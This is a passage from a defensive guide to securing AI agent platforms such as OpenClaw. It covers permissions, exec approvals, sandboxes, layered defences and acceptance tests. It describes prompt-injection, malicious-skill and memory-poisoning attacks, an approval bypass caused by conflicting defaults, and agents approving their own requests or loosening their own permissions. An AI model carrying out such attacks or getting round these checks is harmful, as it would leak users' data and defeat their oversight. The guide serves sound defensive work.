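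These controls can't distinguish an attacker's request from the user's, so they block both. An agent without a messaging tool can't send messages for an attacker, but it also can't reply to the user's friends. The operator has to decide in advance which harms to rule out and which functions are worth the risk.

### Tool permissions

Tool permissions determine which tools the model can call. Docker's *Permissions* gives a sensible order in which deny rules come first, then allow rules, and the session's safety mode handles any call that no rule matches. A specific denial therefore still applies if somebody later adds a broad allow rule.

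Some permissions cover more than their names suggest. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, as of 12 October 2026 an agent with the message tool could by default send messages to other conversations and chat services. If a user connected a family WhatsApp group and a work Slack, the agent could pass information from one to the other. The scheduling tool creates jobs that keep running after the task ends, so an agent that only answers questions shouldn't have it.

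The agent also shouldn't be able to loosen its own permissions. Mint Security warned in February that an attacker could get the agent to change its approval rules through the gateway tool, which manages the platform. The September version of OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* limits that tool to the owner and lists no action for writing to the configuration.

### Exec approvals

A shell tool needs finer control, because one permission covers every program on the machine. Exec approval checks each command separately. In the version of 25 November 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes how this works when the operator has chosen an allowlist with prompts for everything else:

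1. The platform splits a chained command into its parts and compares each one with the agent's allowlist.
2. If every part matches, the command runs. Otherwise the platform asks the user.
3. If the user approves, the platform checks the program file again before starting it, along with any script it can identify. If either has changed since the request, the command doesn't run.
4. If nobody answers, the platform refuses by default.

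A user can also choose to always allow a command. Since release 2026.8.1 this covers only the same arguments in the same folder.

An agent that controls the screen could try to approve its own request. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval windows from the agent's screenshots and rejects the agent's mouse and keyboard input while a request is waiting. This protection doesn't cover browser automation or other companies' automation tools.

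Approvals control which commands can start, but they don't restrict what a command does once it is running. If the allowlist includes an interpreter such as Python, the agent can pass it a whole program as text. A stricter setting requires approval for most code passed this way, but it is off by default.

### How the February defaults cancelled each other

In version 2026.2.9 of OpenClaw, which Mint Security audited, the approval settings for shell commands did not apply on a default installation. Those settings denied commands by default, except for a short list of safe programs, and refused any request that timed out.

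The platform could run a command in a sandbox, on the gateway's own machine or on a paired device. The code checked approvals only for the last two, on the assumption that a sandbox made them unnecessary. Commands were set to run in the sandbox by default, but the sandbox itself was off by default. As a result, the platform computed a decision to deny the command but never applied it, and ran the command directly on the user's machine.

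Each default made sense if the other control was working. An operator who read only the approval settings would have concluded that the agent couldn't run commands freely.

OpenClaw has since changed this behaviour:

| | February 2026 | September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off by default | Off by default |
| Where commands run by default | On the host, through the sandbox path | In a sandbox if there is one, otherwise on the host |
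| Default approval rule on the host | Deny, but not applied on the default path | Run without approval |
| Operator selects a sandbox that isn't running | The command runs on the host | The command fails |

The approval rule had changed by May. The version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* shipped with release 2026.5.7 describes running without prompts, which it calls "YOLO mode", as the default on the host. As in February, commands run on a new user's machine without a prompt. But when an operator asks for a sandbox that doesn't exist, OpenClaw now returns an error instead of running the command unprotected.

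Sandboxing in OpenClaw is off unless an operator turns it on. The September guidance on prompt injection describes it as opt-in, and OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* confirms that the default mode was still "off" on 8 September. A diagram in the July threat model seems to contradict this because it labels the Docker sandbox as the default. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, also from July, explains that Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, is the default type of sandbox once sandboxing is turned on.

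In October OpenClaw described its defaults as conservative. That is fair for access to the agent, because on a regular installation the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine and most chat channels answer a stranger with a pairing code. That description doesn't apply to what the agent can do with a shell after reading a malicious page.

### Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

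When OpenClaw's Docker sandbox is turned on, commands run by default in a container with no network access and a read-only system, and they work in a separate folder instead of the agent's real workspace. The gateway process runs outside the container.

Several settings can weaken the sandbox. In the "non-main" mode, the agent's main session still runs on the host. The sample configuration in the September documentation uses this mode, so an operator who copies it may leave the owner's chat unprotected. The agent also has whatever access the operator grants to folders mounted into the container. An "elevated" option runs commands outside the sandbox.

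The strict defaults can also stop skills from working. A skill can't install software without network access, and the standard container doesn't include Node, which many scripts need. The operator can build a container with the necessary software in advance, which is safer than giving every command network access.

The network setting also doesn't cover everything the agent sends. OpenClaw's list of sandboxed tools includes shell commands and file operations but not web fetch or messaging. The operator should restrict web fetch and messaging through tool permissions.

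An outbound allowlist limits which servers the agent can contact. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper around OpenClaw, holds any request to an unlisted server until the operator reviews it, and an approval lasts for the session. According to NVIDIA's *Which open source stack adds policy based security guardrails*, the default list includes GitHub and the npm software registry. Anyone can open an account on GitHub, so an agent that can write there could still send data to an attacker through an approved site. The list needs to restrict what the agent can do on a site as well as which sites it can reach.

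Credential isolation keeps passwords and access keys where the agent can't read them. OpenClaw's sandboxed commands don't inherit the host's environment variables, and by default the platform blocks mounting folders that commonly hold keys. If a skill needs a key, the operator has to supply it to the container, where a malicious script could read it too. Keeping the key outside and having a separate service add it to approved requests is safer. This prevents theft of the key but not misuse of the account, so the key should also grant few permissions. For example, an agent that checks appointments needs only read access to the calendar.

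### What four platforms have adopted

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compared the protections in four open-source platforms with those of an ordinary operating system. They treated the model as an untrusted user and asked whether each platform would contain it. They tested NemoClaw; OpenClaw, in its default configuration from April; IronClaw, a security-focused reimplementation; and Nanobot, a minimal one. The researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default.

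The evaluation covered 16 attacks, each from a malicious skill or from someone who could message the agent. A monitor in the operating system recorded what happened, and an attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three trials.

| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over how tools run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
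| Isolation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network and message filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Successful attacks in total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The totals leave out attacks that didn't apply to a platform. IronClaw owes part of its result to having fewer features to attack.

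Sandboxing made the clearest difference. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container without changing its code, and successful attacks in the sandboxing category fell from five to one. The container did not improve isolation, because the isolation attacks took place inside the area where the agent was allowed to work. On every platform, one user could extract another user's data, and every agent would message outsiders on request.

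The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the 16 OpenClaw attacks with GPT-5.5, only five succeeded. The platform's protections were the same as before, so the other 11 failed because of the model's behaviour. The researchers hadn't adapted these attacks to GPT-5.5, and better wording might have made more of them succeed. On IronClaw, where they did adapt some attacks, six still worked with GPT-5.5.

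### Permitted tools in combination

Permissions that are reasonable individually can be dangerous in combination. Mint Security pointed out that a deceived agent didn't need the shell to steal credentials. It could read a file with one permitted tool and send the contents out with another, and neither tool required exec approval. Wrapping the returned web page wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the data had already left in the request.

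Fokou cites Willison's term for this situation, the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three blocks this route to data theft. A research agent can read the open web if it has no private files, and an agent that handles tax records can work without a network. This doesn't stop an agent from deleting files or making a payment it is permitted to make.

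Splitting the work between agents also partly answers the objection that narrow permissions make an agent useless, because the user keeps both functions. Some tasks, such as answering a customer's email from private records, need one agent to read untrusted content, access private data and send messages. In those cases, a person can check the recipient and text of each message before the agent sends it.

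### Reader agents and fixed plans

OpenClaw recommends applying this split to incoming text by having a reader agent summarise untrusted mail and web pages. A reader with no tools is safer than one with read-only tools, because even a web fetch can leak private data through the URL it requests.

The split needs careful configuration. OpenClaw's Gmail connection gives each message its own session, but that session has the tools and workspace of whichever agent receives the mail, so the operator has to route mail to the reader. As of September, agents could also message each other by default, and an empty allowlist permitted every pair. The operator should permit only the handoff from the reader to the main agent.

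Because a free-text summary can carry an injection, the reader should return only fixed fields if the task allows it. A reader limited to returning an amount and a date might report the wrong amount, but it cannot pass on an instruction.

Some designs go further and fix the plan before the agent reads any outside text. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a plumber's invoice. One model receives only this request and writes the steps: find the invoice, extract the amount, ask the user to confirm it, and pay the plumber's saved account. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and fills in the amount. An instruction in the invoice to forward the user's mail has no effect, because the program that carries out the plan takes only values from the invoice, not steps. Pirch and colleagues cite a 2025 design of this kind by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues.

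An agent can't fix its plan in advance when the steps depend on what it reads. If the user says "do what my landlord asks in this email", the steps have to come from the email. A fixed plan also doesn't protect the values used in its steps, so something else still has to catch a false amount.

ZoneClaw, the memory system from the previous section, uses a similar separation. In its designers' tests, it stopped nearly all attacks, and the agent still completed most of the users' tasks.

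Fokou's PARALLAX instead puts the separation between the model, which proposes an action, and an independent validator in another process, which decides whether to carry it out. Fokou tested this by skipping the model and sending harmful tool calls straight to the validator, as if the attacker already controlled the agent. The validator blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks with no false positives in the default configuration, and all of them in the strictest one. The test cases were Fokou's own, and they didn't measure how much ordinary work an agent would finish. Some of the validator's checks also use a language model, so the boundary still depends partly on recognising harm.

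### When users approve out of habit

Exec approval prompts are the weakest control in this layer because they depend on the user noticing a malicious command. OpenClaw's threat model rates the remaining risk from manipulated tool parameters as high for this reason. If a user reads one prompt in five carefully and accepts the rest, prompts can stop at most one malicious command in five, however well the platform enforces them.

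Pirch and colleagues list approval fatigue among the known problems of phone permissions that agents are likely to inherit, but they don't measure it, so its size on agent platforms is uncertain. An operator can still plan for it by keeping prompts rare. The platform can run routine commands in a sandbox without a prompt, deny anything the agent never needs, and ask for approval only before unusual actions with lasting effects, such as sending money or deleting records.

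OpenClaw also has an "auto" mode, in which an automated reviewer handles commands that are not on the allowlist. The reviewer can allow a command once if its risk is low or medium, refuse it, or ask a person. This reduces interruptions but again relies on automated judgement, so the operator should keep the sandbox on as well.

### Setting up a personal agent

The order below closes the widest openings first and leaves real accounts until last. The details apply to OpenClaw as of late 2026.

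1. Restrict who can reach the agent. Keep the gateway on the local machine, require a token, and approve each sender.
2. Remove the tools the agent doesn't need, and confine messages to the current conversation.
3. Turn on the sandbox for all sessions, including the main one. Leave its network off and mount no private folders.
4. Choose the "cautious" approval preset for commands on the host. It uses an allowlist, asks about anything else and refuses if nobody answers. Turn on the stricter setting for inline code if the list contains an interpreter.
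5. Send mail and web pages to a reader agent without tools.
6. Test everything with dummy accounts, then connect the real ones with keys that have as few rights as possible.

### Setting up a shared agent

Operators of a shared agent need to decide who can message it before they take any of these steps. In May, OpenClaw advised operators to treat everyone who can message an agent as sharing its tool permissions. If one employee's agent can read the payroll folder, a colleague in the same channel may be able to use the agent to read it too. The platform can restrict tools by sender, but OpenClaw warns that another person's text can still influence the owner's request if both are in the same context.

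1. Divide the users into groups whose members may see each other's data. Give each group its own gateway and credentials, preferably on a separate machine or at least under a separate operating-system account.
2. Create accounts for the agent instead of connecting an employee's own mail or files.
3. Apply the steps for a personal agent to each gateway, with one sandbox per session. By default, all of an agent's sandboxed sessions share a container.
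4. Name an administrator to approve risky commands, so that the person who made a request doesn't also approve it.
5. Copy the logs to a machine the agent can't reach, since attackers could tamper with them on three of the four platforms that Pirch and colleagues tested.

### Checking that each control is in force

OpenClaw can report many of its settings. Its "security audit" command looks for risky configurations, "sandbox explain" shows whether a session is running in a sandbox, and "exec-policy show" lists the approval rules in effect. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* adds that the sandbox report includes the source of each tool restriction, which helps when a setting for one agent overrides the general one.

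These reports are a starting point. OpenClaw itself advises operators to confirm tool access in an actual run, and the February fault is a good reason to do so. The tests below are harmless:

| Control | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Ask for an action that needs a denied tool | The platform offers no such tool or rejects the call |
| Exec approval | Request a harmless command that isn't on the allowlist, and don't answer the prompt | The command doesn't run |
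| Sandbox | Put a dummy file on the host outside the permitted folders and ask the agent to read it | The agent can't find or open it |
| Network limits | Ask the agent to contact a test server by shell command, web fetch and browser | The server's log stays empty |
| Message limits | Ask the agent to write to a second test account | Nothing arrives |
| Credential isolation | Put a dummy key in the host's environment and ask for it | The agent can't retrieve it |
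| Reader agent | Ask the reader to contact an agent other than the main one | The platform rejects the message |

The owner should tell the agent that this is a test and ask it to attempt the action. If the model declines, the control behind it hasn't been tested. The log should show either that the agent attempted the action and the platform stopped it, or that the tool wasn't available. A tester can also use Fokou's method of sending the tool call directly, without the model.

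Each test should run in the owner's main chat, a group chat and a scheduled job, because OpenClaw can apply different rules to each. A final run should confirm that the agent can still do its permitted work. If it can't, somebody will probably loosen the restrictions later without repeating the tests.

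## Combining the layers and finding the gaps

The coverage table below shows how six kinds of defence perform against the five attack classes. It assumes a carefully configured OpenClaw installation from late 2026, with a recent model, content wrapping turned on, ClawHub skills pinned to fixed versions and kept in read-only folders, regular comparisons of stored files, and a sandbox without network access.

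"Stops" means the control prevents the harmful step without judging the text. "Reduces" means it prevents some attacks. "Does not examine" means the attack never passes through the control, and "unknown" means the evidence doesn't show how much the control helps. The permissions row includes exec approval and the sandbox.

| Defence | Openly harmful instruction | Disguised instruction in content | Skill malicious when published | Skill malicious after approval | Persistent attack |
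|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Reduces: strong models decline most | Reduces: repeated attempts can succeed | Reduces: scripts can run unread | Reduces: changes can resemble normal setup | Reduces: a saved rule looks like the user's own |
| Content wrapper | Unknown: no success rate with current models | Unknown: no success rate with current models | Does not examine: skill text counts as trusted | Unknown: depends on which tool fetches the text | Does not examine: memory loads without markers |
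| Marketplace review | Does not examine, unless it comes in a skill | Does not examine: mail and web pages bypass it | Reduces: scanners miss some | Reduces: checks new releases but not remote pages | Does not examine: it has no access to the user's files |
| Post-approval controls | Does not examine: no skill changes | Does not examine: no skill changes | Does not examine: pinning keeps the malicious version | Stops changed skill files, but not changed pages | Reduces: protects skill files but not memory |
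| State checks | Does not examine: no stored state changes | Does not examine: no stored state changes | Does not examine, unless it leaves something behind | Does not examine, unless it leaves something behind | Reduces: false memories can look ordinary |
| Permissions | Reduces: permitted actions remain possible | Reduces: permitted tools can still leak data | Reduces: the sandbox confines scripts | Reduces: the same limits apply to every version | Reduces: can block access to jobs and settings |

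Only one of the 30 cells contains "stops", and that cell covers only changes to a skill's files. Twelve contain "does not examine". Operators should fill in the table again for their own installation, because the marks depend on the settings. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, which makes the permissions row much weaker.

### One attack of each class

These hypothetical attacks use harmless stand-ins for the damage.

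**Openly harmful instruction.** A web page about garden furniture includes an instruction for any agent that reads it to delete a folder of test photos. The page arrives in a content wrapper, and a strong model will probably refuse to follow the instruction. If it doesn't, the deletion fails because the photos are outside the sandbox. The other three defences play no part. Without a sandbox, only the model's judgement would protect the photos.

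**Disguised instruction.** A supplier's email gives a delivery date and says the usual process includes sending a copy of the order to a second test address. The agent has permission to send email because the user wants it to answer suppliers. The wrapper labels the text as outside content, but the model still has to work out that the user didn't ask for the copy. If it gets this wrong, the sandbox won't stop the email, because the agent sends mail through a separate tool. Requiring the user's confirmation before the agent writes to a new recipient could stop it. OpenClaw recommended such a confirmation in its July 2026 threat model.

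**Skill malicious when published.** A skill for converting units has a script that also writes the word "marigold" to a file on the desktop. A scanner may notice that this doesn't fit the skill's purpose. If the scanner misses it, pinning preserves the approved version with the extra step, and the agent runs the script without reading it. The sandbox keeps the file off the real desktop. Li and colleagues describe a much more serious case from December 2025. Researchers at Cato CTRL built a skill that posed as an image converter, and its script ran real ransomware while the agent received normal output.

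**A skill can become malicious after approval.** Suppose a recipe skill reads a list of seasonal ingredients from its author's website. After approval, the author adds an instruction to the page to put a nonsense word on every shopping list. The post-approval controls find nothing because the skill's files and hash haven't changed. The network rules allow the visit because the operator approved the site. The pin would have blocked the instruction if it had come in a new version of the skill. Many skills have this weakness. According to Li and colleagues, the security firm AIR scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, or about one in eight, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions.

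In a persistent attack, a travel brochure leads the agent to save a preference for one hotel chain, and the user then deletes the brochure. A month later, the user asks for a room and the agent chooses that chain. The agent has permission to use the booking tool, and a confirmation prompt would show a plausible hotel. The best remaining chance of detecting the attack is to compare the memory file with an earlier copy, if the user remembers never having expressed the preference.

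### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

The result can be far off when layers tend to miss the same attacks. In an example with assumed figures, three layers each miss 5% of overt attacks and 80% of disguised ones, and 5% of all attacks are disguised. Within each group, the layers fail independently.

Each layer's average miss rate is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 80% = 8.75%.

Multiplying the three averages suggests that 0.0875³, or about 0.07%, of attacks get through. The true share is

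0.95 × 0.05³ + 0.05 × 0.80³ ≈ 2.6%,

which is about 38 times higher.

The multiplication fails because each layer changes the mix of attacks that reaches the next. Disguised attacks make up 5% of what reaches the first layer, 46% of what reaches the second and 93% of what reaches the third. The 8.75% average comes from a mix of mostly overt attacks, so it no longer applies at the later layers. If attackers use only disguised attacks, 0.80³, or 51%, get through the same three layers.

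Adding a fourth layer of the same kind lowers the combined miss rate only from 2.6% to 2.0%. Adding a control that blocks half of all attacks, whether disguised or not, would lower it to 1.3%. Tested alone, that control would miss 50% of attacks, compared with 8.75% for the fourth layer.

For two layers that examine the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula

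P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures. In the example, ρ is about 0.33 for any two layers, so a pair misses 3.4% of attacks instead of the 0.77% that multiplication suggests.

### What happens when researchers test layers together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect for controls that check an agent's actions before they run, using 560 actions that the controls should have blocked. One control was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for known patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

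| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P(all miss)) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. The two judges are worth about 1.3 independent layers, while the rules and the judge are worth about two.

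Improving one control doesn't necessarily improve the whole stack. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few actions that the judges had missed, even though it missed 85.7% of the actions on its own.

These results don't show that fixed rules are strong against an attacker. Yang's attacks weren't adaptive, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Many of the test actions also came from collections that the developers had used to improve the rules. On a separate collection, the rules missed 52.9%.

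Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven safeguards against jailbreaks. Estimates based on testing each safeguard alone were too low in every comparison precise enough to judge. The estimated refusal rate for harmless requests in one test set was also too low, at 60% when the stack refused 83%. The models were small and several years old, so the percentages don't apply to current agents. But wrongful refusals are a general problem, because each added safeguard can block legitimate work that the others would allow.

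### Three causes of shared failure

Similar models often judge the same text. ClawScan and the agent can both be language models, and so can a guardian that rewrites skills and an automated approval reviewer. Choosing models from different developers may not prevent shared errors, because Yang's judges came from more than one company and still missed many of the same actions. Some actions may be hard for any model to judge. Yang estimated that difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how the study measured it. In the coverage table, refusal and the wrapper are even more closely linked, because both depend on the same model's response to the same text.

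Layers may also rely on the same explanation. Suppose a skill's instructions describe an upload as a routine backup. The marketplace's model, the agent and the user at the approval prompt may all accept that explanation, which comes from the skill's author. An independent check needs information that the author doesn't control, such as whether the user's company owns the destination server.

Finally, some attacks skip several layers. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that let a malicious code repository run commands when the agent started, before the user saw the dialog asking whether to trust it. The model had no instruction to refuse, and the attack did not pass through a content wrapper or a marketplace scan. Such attacks can matter even when they are rare. If three independent layers each miss 5% of attacks, and 1% of attacks skip two of the layers, about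 five times as many get through as would if none skipped a layer.

### OpenClaw's own risk ratings

OpenClaw's threat model gives each threat a residual-risk rating, which is meant to take existing defences into account. A separate matrix ranks 13 threats by likelihood and impact. The July copy still had the same version label, "1.0-draft", that OpenClaw used on 4 February.

| Attack class | Closest threat in OpenClaw's model | Residual risk | Matrix |
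|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful instruction | Direct prompt injection | Critical | Critical |
| Disguised instruction in content | Indirect prompt injection | High | High |
| Skill malicious when published | Malicious skill installation | High | Critical |
| Skill malicious after approval | Poisoned skill update | High | Medium |
| Persistent attack | Configuration tampering | Medium | Not listed |

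The two sets of ratings conflict for malicious skills and poisoned updates. The matrix also gives credential theft and unauthorised command execution the same likelihood and impact, but rates one Critical and the other High. The reasons in the individual entries are therefore more useful to an operator than the labels. For example, an operator can learn from the malicious skills entry that these skills run with the agent's privileges and without a sandbox. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also rates code from malicious skills as Critical in its analysis of OpenClaw.

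OpenClaw's threat model differs most from the coverage table on persistence. It has no entry for poisoned memory, and its Medium rating for configuration tampering is too low for an agent that runs skill scripts outside a sandbox. Poisoned memory should be rated at least as high as indirect injection, because it often begins as an indirect injection and remains after the content that carried it is gone.

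OpenClaw also rates direct injection above indirect injection. That ranking makes sense for a shared agent that takes messages from many people, but if a personal agent accepts messages only from its owner, attacks are more likely to arrive through strangers' emails and web pages.

Both ratings for poisoned updates are out of date, one too high and the other too low. The High rating reflects the risk of automatic updates arriving before review was complete, but by November ClawHub was holding back new releases until the checks passed. The Medium rating depends on a low likelihood, which OpenClaw assigned before Zenity found the altered Paperclip skills in August. Those skills were on another marketplace, so ClawHub's change wouldn't have stopped them.

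### The survey with seven empty cells

Chu's survey covers 116 papers published up to April 2026 and sorts attacks and defences by where they act and how long they take. Its seven layers are the model, its planning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, the ecosystem of add-ons, and governance, which includes logging and oversight. The four time scales are immediate, later in the same session, in a later session, and dormant or gradual. This gives 28 cells, and Chu found no defence for seven of them:

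| Layer | Time scales without a defence |
|---|---|
| Model | Same session, later session, dormant or gradual |
| Tools | Dormant or gradual |
| Coordination | Dormant or gradual |
| Add-ons | Later session, dormant or gradual |

Chu reports documented attacks in three of the seven cells. The survey counts papers in six, but a paper needn't document an attack to be counted. One person did all the sorting, and Chu doesn't claim any count is accurate to better than plus or minus one, so an "empty" cell could contain a defence the survey overlooked.

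The survey and the coverage table differ on slow attacks, mostly because they include different kinds of defences. Chu found few defences against these attacks, while the table has more controls on the path of a changed skill than on the path of a malicious email. Chu counted defences in research papers and left out most vendor advisories, whereas the table includes ordinary administrative measures such as pinned versions and file comparisons. A hash check each time a skill loads also works in later sessions, so the add-on cell for later sessions is empty only for operators who haven't set up such a check.

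For memory attacks, the disagreement is reversed. Chu lists several defences that are claimed to work across sessions, while the table's only rating is "reduces". But Chu counted claimed coverage and says actual coverage is worse. Later tests of memory filters by Dash and colleagues support this.

The survey also covers attacks that the table leaves out. Someone could train a hidden trigger into a model before the operator downloads it. Refusal, the wrapper and any guardian running on that model could then fail at once, leaving permissions as the main protection. An operator who runs downloaded models should add a column for this attack. An operator whose agents exchange messages should also add a column for instructions that spread from one agent to another.

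Chu also argues that a control that reads only one layer can't detect an attack entirely in another. This is true by definition, but a control can sometimes stop an attack without detecting it. Most attacks on agents end in a tool call, wherever they start, so a network rule can block a leak without identifying the email that caused it. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes a search for such chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on across incidents. In the coverage table, permissions come closest to one, since they at least reduce every class of attack without relying on the model to recognise it.

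### An acceptance test for the whole stack

An acceptance test runs all the layers together to show which attacks still get through. It can use the same test installation as the tests that check whether each layer works on its own.

Before each run, the tester should write down what would count as harm and where it would appear, such as in a test mailbox, on a test server or in a dummy file. The agent's own records aren't enough. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Mitiga in which a skill sent a developer's entire codebase to an outside server and left the audit log empty.

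A reasonable starting point is 20 different cases per class, each run three times:

| Attack class | What the cases should cover |
|---|---|
| Openly harmful instruction | Web pages, emails and messages from permitted senders |
| Disguised instruction in content | Every kind of content the agent reads and every tool that can send data |
| Skill malicious when published | Harm in the main text, a secondary file and a script |
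| Skill malicious after approval | A new version, a changed web page and a skill file that the agent rewrites |
| Persistent attack | Memory, instruction files, configuration and scheduled jobs |

The skill cases should include disguised versions as well as obvious ones. Test skills should go through a private copy of the scanner and never onto a public marketplace. If twenty cases cause no harm, the true failure rate could still be about 14%, so the classes that could do the most damage need more cases.

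The tester should report results for each class of attack separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested OpenClaw on 47 attack scenarios. With a human approval layer added, OpenClaw stopped up to 91.5% of them, but every configuration stopped less than a third of the sandbox escape attempts. A perfect score also needs checking. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), no attack through add-ons succeeded when OpenClaw ran on GPT-5.4 mini. Other researchers got malicious skills to work on OpenClaw, so this result may reflect the choice of test cases more than the platform's security.

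#### Removing one layer at a time

After testing the full stack, the tester should repeat the cases with one layer missing:

| Layer | How to remove it for the test |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Send the harmful tool call directly, which also bypasses the wrapper |
| Content wrapper | Turn wrapping off where the settings allow it |
| Marketplace review | Install the test skill from a local folder |
| Post-approval controls | Allow updates and make the skill folder writable |
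| State checks | Skip file comparisons and the approval of new memories |
| Permissions | Turn off the sandbox and approvals on a disposable, isolated machine |

An operator can measure what a layer contributes by counting the attacks that cause harm only when that layer is removed. If the count is zero, the layer may be useless, or another layer may be catching the same attacks. Removing both layers will show which. If a class of attack still gets through all the layers, the operator should first consider removing a permission or closing the path the attack uses, because another language-model judge may miss the same attacks.

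The results should list requests for human approval as a separate category, because five conclusions in Yang's study changed depending on whether such a request counted as stopping the action. In the acceptance test, a request should count as a success only if the person who will handle approvals sees the actual prompt and rejects it. Testers should also run a set of legitimate tasks through the full stack, because the layers together may block more work than their separate tests suggest.

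#### Delayed and multi-session cases

*MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for OpenClaw and Claude Code, uses a test that operators can copy. The agent reads the malicious content in one session. If it saves the attacker's rule, the tester removes the original content, starts a new session and gives the agent a task that could trigger the rule. The benchmark separately scores whether the agent saves the rule and whether it acts on it, so the tester can see which step a defence prevented.

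*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) also checks whether the agent kept the planted memory hidden from the user, because a user who learns about a false memory straight away can delete it. Chu recommends at least five session changes between planting an attack and triggering it. Some cases should therefore include several ordinary sessions in between, and others should run long enough for a weekly job to start.

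Tests of skills that change after approval need a similar delay. The tester should let the skill pass every check and complete a normal task before changing its remote page or releasing a new version. A test that changes the page before approval would measure marketplace review instead.

#### When to repeat the test

The operator should repeat the whole test after any of these events:

- The model changes, including the fallback model or the one that reviews commands.
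- The platform gets an update that affects tools, memory, wrapping or permissions.
- The agent gets a new tool, account, message channel or group of users.
- Someone relaxes a sandbox, network or approval rule.
- An attack succeeds on this installation or on a similar one.

A new skill or a new version of one needs only the skill cases, unless it also requires more permissions. A change of scanner also needs the skill cases.

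Operators should take particular care when changing the model. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, OpenClaw without the added approval layer stopped between 17% and 83% of attacks, depending on the model. The model can also change without the operator's knowledge. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but the service used Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, only a field recording the model for each call revealed the switch. Operators should log that field and repeat the test if the value is unexpected.
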